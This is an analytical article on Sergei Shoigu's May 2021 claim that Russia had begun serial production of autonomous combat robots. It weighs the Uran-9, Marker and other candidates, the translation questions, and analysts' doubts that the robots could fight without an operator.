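# Sergei Shoigu's 2021 claim that Russia had begun serial production of autonomous combat robots

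## What Shoigu said on 21 May 2021

On 21 May 2021 Sergei Shoigu, Russia's defence minister from 2012 to 2024, announced that Russia had begun serial production of combat robots "capable of fighting on their own". He did not name the weapon. Russian officials usually call an armed machine with no crew aboard a "combat robot". Russian firms had been showing prototypes of such machines for several years, but Shoigu's announcement, taken literally, meant that Russia was now regularly manufacturing a weapon that could fight without a person directing it.

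"The serial production of combat robots has begun," Shoigu said. He said that what had emerged was "not simply experimental" but robots that could be shown in science-fiction films because they were able to fight on their own. He added that large-scale work was under way on "what is called tomorrow's weapons". The English wording comes from TASS, the Russian state news agency, and BM.ge, a Georgian business news site, reprinted it.

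The Russian terms for serial production, серийное производство (*seriynoye proizvodstvo*), and combat robots, боевые роботы (*boyevye roboty*), are standard military vocabulary. The phrase about fighting can be translated in more ways. Judging by the range of translations, Shoigu probably used самостоятельно (*samostoyatelno*), an everyday adverb that can mean "on their own", "independently" or "autonomously" and could also describe a child getting dressed without help. If so, the technical connotation of "autonomously" came from the translators.

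### The lecture and its audience

Shoigu made the remark in a lecture, though later retellings often place it in a television programme. TASS's *Shoigu speaks about Russian army’s breakthrough at educational marathon New Knowledge* puts him at that event on Friday 21 May. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish daily that carried the Anadolu news agency's version the next morning, also reported that he spoke at New Knowledge, which it described as a three-day educational conference. The mention of television comes from *Weapons of the future* (2021), an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which reported that Shoigu spoke to Zvezda, the defence ministry's own channel, "during" the forum. But the words RT quoted match the TASS quotation almost phrase for phrase, including the reference to science-fiction films. The simplest reading is that Shoigu said them once, in the lecture, and that Zvezda broadcast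 them.

New Knowledge was a public showcase for Russian science and technology. It ran from 20 to 22 May with sessions in eight cities from Kaliningrad to Vladivostok, according to ZALA AERO (2021), a Russian drone maker that sent a speaker. Many people followed it remotely, and TASS's *Edward Snowden’s interview scheduled for Thursday at New Knowledge marathon*, a notice for the follow-up event that September, calls the May event an online marathon. The audience included students at Siberian Federal University, who on the day of Shoigu's lecture watched a talk on fake news by the Kremlin's press secretary, Dmitry Peskov, and a conversation with Elon Musk, according to the university's *Elon Musk tells SibFU students how to be useful to the world* (2021).

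The rest of the lecture was also promotional, and Shoigu was not there to give procurement details. He told the audience that 86 per cent of Russia's nuclear forces met the latest requirements, that no other army had reached such a level, and that builders had finished the National Defence Command Centre in 333 days. TASS's summary of the lecture did not mention robots; the agency reported that remark separately. Shoigu compared weapons with fiction more than once. RT reported that he said in the same appearance that laser weapons had been "merely fiction some 20 years ago" and were now reality. Interfax's *Drones, combat robots evolve into serious weapon* reports that on 6 August he told workers at the Krasmash plant in Krasnoyarsk that combat robots had existed only in science-fiction films a decade earlier. His August remarks, as Interfax quoted them, mentioned a new robotics centre and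 more than 300 new programmes to train specialists, but did not include the claim that the robots fight on their own. This does not retract the May claim, since a robot that fights alone would still need people to maintain and deploy it, but it does make that claim look less like a settled official description.

### "Mass production" and artificial intelligence

RT and Anadolu both wrote "mass production" where TASS had "serial production". The terms are not equivalent, because serial production can be a short run.

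Some reports also added artificial intelligence (AI) to Shoigu's statement. RT wrote that he was "referring to war robots equipped with artificial intelligence", but that phrase was RT's own and not part of its quotation from him. Al Jundi, a military magazine in the United Arab Emirates, began its account by describing robots that have AI and fight "without human intervention", but the words it then attributed directly to Shoigu include neither idea. It also reported him as saying that the army was forming units of 20 robots each. The ministry had given the same figure on 9 April, when it separately announced a first unit with 20 Uran-9 combat vehicles, according to TASS.

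The addition also appeared in specialist literature. A chapter on unmanned systems in *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021), published by the London policy institute Chatham House four months after the lecture, dates the announcement correctly but paraphrases Shoigu as announcing "mass production of military robots with AI that can fight autonomously". A reader would reasonably attribute the whole claim to Shoigu.

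The published quotations suggest that Shoigu did not mention AI. He could have used the term in a passage of the lecture that no agency quoted, but a remark from a few weeks earlier suggests otherwise. Vladimir Karnozov, reporting for *Asia Pacific Defence Reporter* on Shoigu's address to army officers at Nakhabino, outside Moscow, summarized him as saying that serial production of robotic systems had begun, in the belief that AI would considerably expand their capabilities in the "not-so-distant future". In that account, AI was a future improvement. Journalists probably added AI to their reports in May because a machine that fights by itself seemed to require it. That inference is weak, since a landmine contains no AI but attacks without anyone deciding to at the moment it explodes.

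### What Shoigu left out

RT and Chatham House noted that Shoigu did not specify a system, and military experts went on to debate which one he meant. Chatham House listed eleven ground robots that Russian enterprises had built by 2021, including mine-clearing and firefighting machines as well as armed ones.

The quotations also don't include a quantity, a manufacturer, a contract or a delivery date. Shoigu did not say whether the robots moved on land, in the air or under water, and RT's list of possibilities ranged from a small tracked vehicle to Poseidon, a nuclear-capable underwater drone. The most serious omission is how much control humans would have. "Fighting on their own" could describe any of three things that militaries and lawyers treat as quite different weapons: a vehicle that drives itself while a soldier fires its gun, a vehicle that attacks a target an officer has marked on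 a map, or a vehicle that hunts for targets without human approval.

The term "combat robot" does not narrow the choice. Thomas (2021) points out in *Russian Robotics* that armies have used some form of robot in combat since at least the Second World War, which was long before any machine could recognise a target. Russian officials call the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm gun and anti-tank missiles, a combat robot, but its operator sits up to 4 km away, according to Chatham House. The term can also suggest autonomy. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, gives *boyevye roboty* as a common Russian term for what English speakers call "killer robots".

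### Who drives, who aims and who fires

Nadibaidze, who surveyed Russian military writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, places weapons on a spectrum from remotely controlled to fully autonomous, with a broad range in between that have some automated or autonomous features. An automated machine carries out a task by following a fixed sequence of actions or rules, while an autonomous one performs a task that a person would ordinarily perform, without detailed rules for each step, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. Nadibaidze uses the legal scholar Christof Heyns's definition of an autonomous weapon as a robotic weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human input.

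Suppose that a commander sends an armed tracked vehicle to attack a trench held by enemy infantry.

| Level of control | Who drives | Who picks the target | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A soldier, over a radio or cable link | A soldier watching the vehicle's cameras | A soldier, over the same link |
| Automated attack | Software, along a route that a person plotted | A person, before the vehicle sets off | Software, at the point fixed in its instructions |
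| Autonomous weapon | Software, which finds its own way | Software, from what its sensors detect | Software, without asking for approval |

If hills or jamming cut the signal to a remote-controlled vehicle, the soldier operating it can no longer see the trench or fire on it. The automated vehicle can carry on without a signal, but it only follows its script. It drives to the set point and fires at the set coordinates, even if the defenders have left or friendly troops have taken the trench. An autonomous weapon could detect that the defenders had moved 200 metres to the left and attack them there, but it could also misidentify a group of farmers as the defenders.

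Real machines mix these levels, so it helps to consider each function separately. A vehicle that steers itself around obstacles while a distant soldier controls the gun moves autonomously, but it is not an autonomous weapon in Heyns's sense. Target recognition alone does not make it one either. RT reported that in the summer of 2020 a T-14 Armata tank with no crew aboard had detected various targets with the help of AI. Detecting a target is a step towards attacking it, but a person can still make every decision that follows.

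According to Chatham House, the Russian defence ministry and the experts around it pictured autonomous ground robots that would eventually find their way through unfamiliar terrain and act against targets "they have been assigned", without direct human participation. Such a machine would fight on its own in the ordinary sense, but it would not meet the stricter definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person would still have chosen its targets. Shoigu could therefore have been sincere and still have been describing a machine that fell short of that definition. Chatham House placed even this more modest machine in the future, and described the clash of Russian robots with enemy ones as "potentially still many years away".

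Outsiders find it hard to check such claims because a remotely controlled vehicle can look identical to an autonomous one. In March 2021, two months before the lecture, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya suggested that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had been programmed to select and attack targets autonomously during the civil war there. News media presented the case as the first use of a killer robot, but Nadibaidze notes that it remains unclear whether the drone was operating autonomously when it attacked. Photographs cannot settle this, so the evidence has to come from the weapon's software, its logs or the people who used it.

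### Serial production

A manufacturer builds a prototype to learn whether a design works. Engineers may build two or three different versions and rebuild them after each round of trials. Serial production starts once the design has settled and the factory makes repeated copies for delivery to users. Outsiders can sometimes see evidence of this change, such as a purchase contract with quantities and dates, and matching vehicles in ordinary units. A robot displayed at an arms fair or taken to a war zone for a trial may still be a prototype.

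Serial production need not involve large numbers. Twenty vehicles of one fixed design, built under contract for one army unit, would qualify. Few English speakers would call that mass production, which suggests thousands of machines, so the wording in RT and Anadolu made the claim sound larger than it did in TASS. Shoigu later gave a rough hint of the scale. TASS's *Strike robots to participate in Zapad-2021 Russia-Belarus joint strategic drills* (2021) reports that he promised at an arms forum on 26 August that "not just one or two such robots" would appear at the next month's exercise. That is compatible with a short production run but hard to reconcile with mass production.

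Shoigu had spoken about serial production before May 2021. Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018) reports that he presented it as possible that year, and Karnozov writes that at Nakhabino, Shoigu had already described it as under way. The lecture added the claim that the robots could fight without help, but no quoted detail supported it.

Whether Russia had moved from prototypes to repeated manufacture of a settled design by the spring of 2021 is a separate question from whether the robots it was making could fight without an operator. A factory can produce hundreds of remotely controlled vehicles, and a laboratory can build a single vehicle that picks its own targets.

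## Robot plans, targets and earlier promises, 2014 to April 2021

When Shoigu announced serial production in May 2021, he was reporting on a programme he had approved himself. Before 2014, different departments of the Russian defence ministry worked on robots without coordination or a clear plan, according to *Russia to develop further robotics amid foreign advanced military robots*, a 2016 TASS article republished by the trade site Army Recognition. A government resolution of 15 February 2014 led the ministry to set up a Main Robotics Research and Test Centre. That October, Shoigu approved a programme with the short title "Robotization 2025".

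Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, gives the programme's full title as "Creation of Prospective Military Robotics through 2025" in *Red Robots Rising* (2017). He adds that the ministry formed a robotics commission headed by Shoigu. Nadibaidze describes the commission's job as making the ministry's departments follow a common approach. From 2016 the ministry also ran an annual conference on robots, where officers, officials and manufacturers discussed what the forces would need over the next 10 to 20 years. Bendett thought the new offices had brought some order but warned that several had overlapping duties and might interfere with each other's work.

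In a discussion published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020), Bendett said the programme is a classified document covering aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. Outsiders therefore know its contents mainly from what officials chose to make public.

Its appeal to the military was partly economic. *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a RAND Corporation study (Marcinek and Han, 2023), found a growing consensus in Russia that fairly cheap robots could make an opponent's high-tech weapons too expensive to be worth using. Robots would also reduce losses and the need for soldiers. Neither benefit requires autonomy, since a crew steering its vehicle from a truck two kilometres away is already safer than one inside it. The TASS article likewise defined robotisation to include any unmanned or highly automated technology that made troops "fully or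 partially redundant" on dangerous missions.

### The 30 per cent target

The programme's best-known goal was a 30 per cent share for robots by 2025. Nadibaidze attributes the goal to the ministry's 2014 programme and describes it as 30 per cent of "combat power" becoming robotised, or partially or fully autonomous. Nadibaidze's source is a 6 November 2014 article by the Russian business outlet RBC, whose headline, in Nadibaidze's translation, refers to robots' share of the "armament structure". The wording therefore already differed between the Russian report and its English summary.

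Other accounts are closer to RBC's headline. Thomas cites a 2017 article in the Russian army's journal, in which an S. Popov expected robots to reach 30 per cent of the army's "weaponry and hardware structure". This was probably Sergei Popov, whom Al Defaiya's *Russian Army to Receive Next Generation Robots by 2025* (2016) identifies as head of the ministry's robotics centre. If so, the wording comes from someone close to the programme, and the 30 per cent was most likely a share of weapons and equipment. Re: Russia's *The Fight Against the Human Factor* (2023), a review of the RAND study, also refers to a share of weapons systems.

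In some retellings, the percentage refers to vehicles instead. This may come from a statement about the United States. *The Rise of Russia’s Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Russian specialist who wrote in 2016 that the American armed forces expected robots to make up 30 per cent of their combat vehicles by 2030. The percentage is the same as in the Russian target, but the deadline is different.

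Sources also disagree about who set the target. *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (January 2016) presents it as the goal of a military research programme that the Military-Industrial Commission had approved. This state body coordinates the armed forces' needs with the arms industry and is separate from Shoigu's robotics commission. The 2016 text survives on a blog and is weak evidence. The RBC headline, which appeared within weeks of Shoigu approving the programme, attributed the promise to the ministry. Most likely the ministry set the target and the Military-Industrial Commission at most endorsed it.

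The result could depend heavily on what is counted. Suppose that a unit with 70 armoured vehicles receives 30 small, hand-launched reconnaissance drones. Robots now make up 30 per cent of its main equipment by number, but they have added no firepower, and someone measuring combat power would probably find a much smaller share. Russia had also been buying drones in quantity. In March 2018 Shoigu said that the army's drone fleet had grown from 160 to almost 1,800 in a few years, Interfax reported.

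None of these versions required a robot to fight without an operator. The January 2016 text included "remotely-controlled" platforms. According to Re: Russia, RAND's researchers thought Russia could reach 30 per cent "only on paper", because official documents used terms such as "robotic systems" and "artificial intelligence" for the simple automation of equipment previously operated by hand.

The 30 per cent target is also easy to confuse with an older, much broader one. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered that modern equipment make up 70 per cent of the armed forces' weapons by 2020. Shoigu declared this goal met and then made AI one of the next aims. The 70 per cent goal concerned the age and standard of equipment, so a new crewed tank counted towards it just as a robot did.

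### Promises before 2018

Officials began promising armed robots as soon as the programme started. In August 2014 a defence ministry spokesman, Dmitry Andreyev, said Russia expected robots to protect its intercontinental missile sites by 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014). Each robot weighed 900 kg, carried a 12.7 mm machine gun and could reach 45 km/h. The newspaper called it an "automatic weapons system", but Andreyev called it a "remote-controlled firing system".

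The idea of a robot that fights by itself also long predated Shoigu's lecture. In February 2016 Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, told a Moscow newspaper about plans to introduce combat robots "able to act independently on the battlefield", in the paraphrase of The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016). The same article quoted Viktor Murakhovsky, a Russian military expert, who said that nobody could talk of a serious leap forward in robotics until AI had been developed. When Shoigu claimed in May 2021 that serial production had begun, the ambition was at least five years old.

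### The March 2018 forecast

On 15 March 2018, at a public forum called "Russia: the land of opportunities", someone asked Shoigu whether soldiers would soon fight with remote-controlled equipment and act only as pilots and coordinators. "Why near future? This is already a reality," he replied, according to Interfax. He said that state and army tests of combat robots were nearly complete and that he hoped serial production would begin "as early as this year". He added that mine-clearing robots were already in serial production.

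Interfax listed several armed machines then on trial or on offer. The Nerekhta, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun, had just been through winter tests, and an officer in the ministry's research directorate had said troops would receive it. The Uran-9 was still in testing. Kalashnikov, the arms maker, had built a seven-tonne vehicle called the Soratnik but said it would not go into serial production.

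The next day, Bendett (2018) concluded in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots* that Shoigu probably meant ground robots, because Russia had been manufacturing unmanned aircraft for years. Bendett found little concrete evidence of when the military might start using them, although a general had just said that official tests of the Uran-9 would finish that year. Bendett also stressed that Shoigu had "specifically" referred to remote-controlled machines. Bendett thought Russia was concentrating on weapons with a human operator because real autonomy on the battlefield was "proving elusive".

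That reading slightly overstates Shoigu's precision. In Interfax's account of the 2018 exchange, the questioner used the term "remote-controlled", and Shoigu accepted it without using it himself. Still, he answered a direct question about remote control by giving combat robots as an example, and three years later he said that they could fight on their own.

### The Uran-9

The Uran-9 was the machine closest to production. The 766th Production and Technological Enterprise builds it at Nakhabino. It weighs about 12 tonnes and carries a 30 mm automatic cannon, a 7.62 mm machine gun, Ataka anti-tank missiles and Shmel-M launchers, which fire incendiary or explosive rockets. Interfax gave its range as 5,000 metres by day and 3,000 at night. Allik and colleagues describe it as a support and reconnaissance vehicle not designed for independent operations.

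A complete system has four of these vehicles and a control post on a KamAZ truck, where the operators work, according to The EurAsian Times, an Indian news site. Bendett's *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018) gives a design range of 3 km between operator and vehicle, which a team of vehicles could extend to 6 km, perhaps because each vehicle can relay the signal to the next.

Bendett reported in 2017 that the director of the Uran-9's manufacturer had said humans would make the final decision on when and how to fire, to prevent "robots rebelling against operators due to programming errors". Others often described the vehicle as able to drive itself to a target that a person had chosen and destroy it. In April 2021 Bendett told Breaking Defense (*Inside Russia’s Robot Army*, 2021) that all the public data on the vehicle's tests still showed a human operator directing it.

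### The trial in Syria

Yuri Borisov, a deputy defence minister, confirmed in 2018 that Russia had sent the Uran-9 to Syria, where Russian forces were fighting for the government of Bashar al-Assad. Some observers doubted that the vehicle had been used in combat there. SOFREP, an American military news site, pointed out that Russia wanted publicity for the Uran-9 to help export sales but had shown no evidence of it in action, whereas the mine-clearing Uran-6 had appeared many times.

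Much better evidence came from Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute. He presented the results of the Syrian trial at a conference in St Petersburg on 3–6 April 2018, less than three weeks after Shoigu's forecast. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* summarised his report. The article describes failures during "combat missions" but no specific engagement with an enemy, so it is better evidence that the trial took place than that the robots did much fighting.

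The worst problem was the radio link. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the vehicle reliably at an average of only 300–500 metres, compared with a design range of 3 km according to Bendett. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. These failures also show that the vehicle depended on remote control. One that could fight on its own would have had some way to continue when the signal dropped, and would not have needed a control post within a few hundred metres of the fighting.

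The Uran-9 also had trouble moving and shooting. Its suspension springs and the rollers that support and guide its tracks were unreliable, and it needed frequent repairs in the field. The cannon fired late six times and failed once. Anisimov also recorded eight failures in the circuits that launch the anti-tank missiles. Nothing stabilised the weapons or sights, so they shook when the vehicle crossed rough ground, and it had to stop to fire. Bendett later noticed a sign of this in a publicity video, where the Uran-9 fired its machine gun on the move but its cannon only when standing still.

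The operators could not see well either. With their cameras and sensors, they could identify targets no more than 2 km away, so they could not make full use of weapons with an advertised range of 5 km unless someone else spotted targets for them. Their screens were monochrome and low-resolution. The sight's thermal channel, which shows warm objects in the dark, failed twice, and an optical device for detecting enemy sights produced many false signals.

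Anisimov concluded that combat robots would be unable to fight effectively in ordinary combat for another 10 to 15 years, until 2028 at the earliest. Until then, he proposed using them with other troops against fixed and well-defended positions, preferably once and with repair crews nearby. Bendett thought the trial was a logical step in developing a new weapon and that a first trial might well produce faults, but he was surprised that a machine so heavily tested and publicized had so many at once.

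Even so, Kalashnikov's general director, Vladimir Dmitriev, later told Russian state media that the army had adopted the Uran-9 and that work on a first production order was well advanced, judging by an awkwardly translated quotation in Task & Purpose, an American military news site. Allik and colleagues mention reports from September 2018 of an upgrade that raised the number of Shmel rockets from six to twelve. The extra rockets would not have improved the radio link. In January 2022 Nadibaidze wrote that the developers were still trying to correct the failures from Syria.

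### The Nakhabino visit

On 9 April 2021, six weeks before the lecture, Shoigu visited the plant at Nakhabino to check on its defence orders. The ministry announced that the army would set up its first strike-robot unit, with five Uran-9 systems, or 20 combat vehicles, according to TASS's *Russian Army to set up first military unit armed with strike robots*. Until then the army had used the Uran-9 only as separate systems. An experimental unit at one of the ministry's research centres would work out how squads should use the robots, and would later train operators for ordinary units.

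The army was therefore buying the Uran-9 before it had decided how to use it in combat. European Security & Defence's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024) says Russia never had time to finish working this out before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Forming First Robotic Military Units*, an analysis from the same month, warned that trees, terrain and buildings could still block the radio signals and that the robots were highly vulnerable to jamming.

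Shoigu's quoted remarks at the plant were more restrained than his lecture. According to Karnozov, he said "Deliveries commenced" and described robots as a way to assist and replace people in the most dangerous places. He promised heavier mine-clearing machines and robots for reconnaissance and for detecting radiation and chemicals. TASS's report on the same visit, *Russia’s top brass to continue work on expanding family of combat robots*, described the plant's tracked chassis as a base for "remote-controlled vehicles and mobile robots".

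Reports of how many Uran-9s existed by then look inconsistent at first, partly because some count systems and others count vehicles.

| When reported | Systems | Combat vehicles | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 5, plus 2 separate vehicles | 22 | Supplied to the military |
| 9 April 2021 | 5 | 20 | Planned for the first strike-robot unit |
| 9 April 2021 | 5 more | 20 | Built and ready for delivery |

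The EurAsian Times reported the January delivery and the further batch, which it attributed to the defence ministry. The 20 vehicles for the new unit were probably not a third group. The army could have equipped the unit with the vehicles it already had or with those waiting at the plant. Either way, the total would be 42 if the two separate robots were also Uran-9s. The further batch appears in only one of these reports, and without it the total falls to 22.

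Either number is small, but so were Russia's deliveries of new tanks. Fediushko (2021) reported for the defence publisher Janes on 11 August that the army had received 26 T-90M tanks and 60 BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicles so far that year. The periods do not match exactly, since the first Uran-9s had arrived by January, and a T-90M is roughly four times as heavy as a Uran-9. Even so, the T-90M was clearly in serial production, although the army had received only 26 in seven months. Repeated batches of one design, each made up of a control truck and four vehicles, are good evidence that the Uran-9 was too. But they do little to show progress towards the 30 per cent target, because the army had thousands of crewed tanks and infantry fighting vehicles.

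### What officials had reason to announce

By the spring of 2021 Shoigu had good reason to announce serial production. He had approved the robotics programme and led its commission, and the production he had forecast for 2018 was more than two years overdue. The target date of 2025 was less than four years away, and the plant at Nakhabino had now made deliveries that he could report. These circumstances may have shaped his lecture, and they would explain why he gave the same production news in both April and May, but this is an inference, since he did not explain his choice of words.

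Remotely controlled vehicles would also have counted towards the target, so the target does not explain why Shoigu said that the robots could fight on their own. Prestige is a likelier motive, although this too is an inference. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian arms-control specialist whom Nadibaidze quotes, had written in 2017 that combat robots were a symbol of the armed forces' revival, a promising export and a signal that Russia could challenge American technology. Putin had also declared 2021 the Year of Science and Technology. Ten days before the lecture, the science ministry announced new postage stamps showing four Russian robots.

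## Which machines could have been meant, and why analysts doubted the claim

Four months after the lecture, Chatham House wrote of vehicles that "may eventually fit Shoigu's definition", without trying to identify the machine he meant. The wording suggests that its researchers thought none fit it yet.

To match the whole announcement, a machine had to be in serial production by 21 May 2021 and able to fight without an operator. The table shows how the main candidates compare on both conditions, based mostly on descriptions by Chatham House and Nadibaidze.

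| Machine | What it was in 2021 | In serial production by May? | Able to fight without an operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uran-9 | Tracked vehicle with a 30 mm gun and missiles | Probably, in small batches | Disputed; public tests showed an operator |
| Marker | Test vehicle for new software | No | It could drive itself; no evidence on attacking |
| Nerekhta | Small tracked vehicle for scouting, fire support and supply | Unclear | No evidence |
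| Udar | Prototype on the chassis of the BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicle | No | A goal for the future |
| Shturm | Heavy vehicle on a T-72 tank chassis, for fighting in cities | No; first contract in August 2021 | No evidence |
| Soratnik | Seven-tonne armed vehicle | No; its maker had ruled this out | Potential autonomous mode |
| Orion | Armed drone | Possibly, in small numbers | No; crews flew it remotely |
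| Kub and Lancet | Drones that dive on a target and explode | Unclear; still awaiting army purchase | A concept for the Lancet only |

### Marker and its 100 km drive

Marker was the best candidate for an autonomous robot. The Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that Russia set up in 2012 as its answer to the American defence research agency DARPA, began the project in 2018. According to Chatham House, the foundation used the vehicle to test computer vision, driverless movement, voice commands and swarm control. It was also testing neural networks, which learn from examples, to help with decisions and carry out tasks independently. Marker was also well known, and appeared on one of the postage stamps issued ten days before the lecture.

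Marker's developer said the robot travelled 100 km "in fully autonomous mode" in the summer of 2021, according to Shephard Media's *Russian UGVs make headway of sorts*. Shoigu made his claim in May, before that drive, so he cannot have been describing it, although he may have known of earlier tests.

If the developer's account is right, the drive was an achievement in navigation. Over 100 km, the software had to find passable ground, detect and avoid obstacles, and track its position. An armed vehicle with that ability could keep moving when jamming or buildings cut its radio link, which the Uran-9 had failed to do in Syria.

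But the drive did not test whether Marker could choose and attack a target. Driving software only has to avoid a soldier, a farmer or a tree stump, and it can stop if it cannot tell them apart. Targeting software has to distinguish between them, often at long range and when the soldier is hiding, and a shot cannot be undone.

Marker's next job also mainly tested its movement. In October 2021 the foundation handed a wheeled version to Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, for trials at the Vostochny launch site. There it patrolled by itself, using cameras and sensors to avoid obstacles, according to Nadibaidze, who called the patrol experimental. Roscosmos was only starting to consider robot guards, and CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021) reported that the agency's initial study of the idea would cost 564,500 roubles, about $7,500.

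Shoigu's own words are the strongest evidence that he did not mean Marker. Marker was designed as an experimental platform, but he said that the new robots were "not simply experimental", or "not just some experimental prototypes" in RT's translation, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

One Russian experiment automated more than driving. Nadibaidze cites a report of 22 August 2021 in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper, about a drone that found a target and sent its coordinates to a ground vehicle. The vehicle's software would then decide whether to attack, while an operator watched through the cameras. If the newspaper described this accurately, the pair came close to Heyns's definition of an autonomous weapon. But the operator may have been able to intervene, and an experiment reported in August is poor evidence of serial production in May.

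### The other ground robots

Engineers instead built the Udar and the Shturm by converting armoured vehicles that the army already had. Rostec, the state arms conglomerate behind the Udar, said that designing such a robot from scratch would take many years. According to Chatham House, Russian military commentators who favoured conversion also argued that the existing vehicles were larger and better protected, while smaller robots had to be transported to the fighting and unloaded.

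The Udar was still a prototype in 2021. Nadibaidze writes that it could reportedly use sensors to move around a battlefield by itself, and cites a TASS headline from 11 February 2021 that the Udar "will learn to fight on autopilot". Shoigu made a similar claim three months later, but not in the future tense. He may have combined the ambitions for robots like the Udar with the production news from Nakhabino, though nothing he is quoted as saying confirms this.

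Shoigu could not have meant the Shturm, because the defence ministry took over its development in 2019 and signed the first contract to acquire it only in August 2021, three months after the lecture.

There is less evidence about the Nerekhta. The Degtyaryov arms plant developed it with the Advanced Research Foundation, and it can be equipped for different jobs, including reconnaissance and carrying ammunition. An officer said in 2018 that troops would receive it, but neither Chatham House nor Nadibaidze describes repeated deliveries or a Nerekhta that chose its own targets. The Soratnik had neural networks and a potential autonomous mode, according to Nadibaidze, but Kalashnikov said in 2018 that it would not go into serial production.

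### Armed drones

Shoigu did not say that the robots moved on land, so he could have meant aircraft. The military acquired the Orion in late 2020, and it became Russia's first official combat drone in service. But Nadibaidze writes that human operators still controlled Russia's drones remotely.

The Kub and the Lancet are loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area until they dive on a target and destroy themselves. Rostec announced in February 2021 that it had tested both in Syria. Chatham House also described a plan for "aerial mining", in which several Lancets would patrol an area of sky or ground and fly at any intruder they detected. A Lancet used this way would be close to an autonomous weapon, because the person launching it would not know exactly what it would hit. But in September 2021, Chatham House still referred to the Russian military's "eventual acquisition" of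 both drones.

The way Shoigu talked about robots also suggests that he did not mean aircraft. Interfax reported that in his speech at the Krasmash plant on 6 August, he discussed attack drones and then described robots as another factor in warfare. He treated the two subjects separately again later that month.

### What Shoigu said in August

The best clue to what Shoigu meant is an interview he gave to Zvezda on 26 August 2021, at the Army 2021 arms forum. According to TASS, he said that combat robots were now in "industrial production", that there were "already dozens of combat strike robots", and that their weapons had a range of up to 5 km.

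All three details fit the Uran-9. Between 22 and 42 of them seem to have existed by April, its advertised range was 5,000 metres by day, and the army planned to equip a "strike robot" unit with it. The Nerekhta's machine gun had a much shorter range. The Udar, a robot on a BMP-3 chassis, might have carried missiles with a similar range to the Uran-9's, but there were not dozens of Udars.

Earlier evidence also suggests that Shoigu meant the Uran-9. When he announced deliveries at Nakhabino in April, the machines on show included the Uran-6, the Uran-14 and the Uran-9, according to Karnozov. The Uran-6 clears mines and the Uran-14 fights fires, so the Uran-9 was the only combat robot of the three. Al Jundi's account of the May announcement also mentions units of 20 robots, the size of the planned Uran-9 unit.

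The Uran-9 is therefore by far the most likely candidate, although Shoigu never confirmed it. His August remarks support his claim about production but not his claim about autonomy, since TASS does not quote him as repeating that the robots could fight on their own. His assurances also warrant caution, because he said at the same forum that all the weapons problems found in Syria had been fixed, yet developers were still working on the Uran-9's faults five months later.

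### Why analysts doubted the autonomy

Bendett most directly challenged the idea of an autonomous Uran-9 in an interview that Breaking Defense published in April 2021. The interview appeared at least three weeks before the lecture, so Bendett was not responding to Shoigu. Bendett noted that an operator directed the Uran-9 in all its public tests, and said that every Russian ground robot and drone operated "with constant human supervision". Bendett thought the technology of the day did not allow truly autonomous military systems.

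Bendett also described several projects in which Russian developers wanted the robot to find its own way to a target and then wait for a person to approve the strike. Defence ministry officials argued that a machine should never be fully autonomous because it could not reproduce a soldier's experience of making decisions. In other discussions, however, officials treated full autonomy as almost inevitable.

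This case rests on public information, and Russia could have run secret tests. But the ministry had publicised the Uran-9 heavily and would have had strong reason to show it attacking a target unaided if it could. Bendett's description and Shoigu's claim could both be right only if Russia had kept the ability secret or had taken just a few weeks to add it to a vehicle already in production.

However, Nadibaidze writes that the Uran-9 "can operate both by remote control and autonomously", but cites no test to support this. Nadibaidze also writes that Russian robots actually in use "remain remotely operated". Both statements could be true if the Uran-9 had an autonomous mode that the army did not use, or one that covered only driving. Autonomous targeting would have been harder than driving because operators in Syria had struggled to identify distant targets through the vehicle's cameras and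 sensors, and software would have had to use the same equipment unless engineers replaced it.

The three assessments are not fully independent. Bendett co-wrote the Chatham House paper with five others, and Nadibaidze cites its chapter on robots for the statement about remote operation. Their agreement is therefore closer to one well-informed reading of the public evidence than to three separate findings.

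None of these analysts dismissed the robots as a sham. The Breaking Defense article on Bendett's interview said Russia was building neither "useless Potemkin robots for propaganda purposes" nor the Terminator. Nadibaidze judged that Russia was better at automated and remote-controlled weapons than at machine learning. Russia accounted for about 17 per cent of the world's military robotics patents from 2005 to 2019, but depended on foreign semiconductors and was not among the top ten countries for AI publications. This makes it quite believable that Russia was serially producing a remote-controlled vehicle, but much less believable that the vehicle was autonomous.

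Some Russian analysts had a more basic doubt about whether such robots would survive. According to Chatham House, they argued that vehicles like the Uran-9 would be "annihilated by heavy artillery fire" in a battle between large armoured forces. They thought the robots should be kept for reconnaissance or low-intensity conflicts.

### Reactions after the lecture

Detailed expert responses to the announcement came slowly. CNA's nominally biweekly newsletter on Russian AI was an obvious place for one, but no issues appeared between the 22nd, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021), on 12 March and the 23rd on 8 October. The October issue listed 19 news items, including a new training course for commanders of drone units, but none on Shoigu's robots. Because the issues were almost seven months apart, the omission does not show that CNA's researchers thought the claim unimportant.

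On 3 June, 13 days after the lecture, Nadibaidze published a post on the website of AutoNorms, a research project on autonomous weapons, asking in the title whether Russia's official discourse on human control was changing. In the January 2022 study, Nadibaidze cited that post alongside the statement that Russia did not officially argue for replacing humans with fully autonomous weapons. On that reading, Shoigu's remark had not changed Russian policy.

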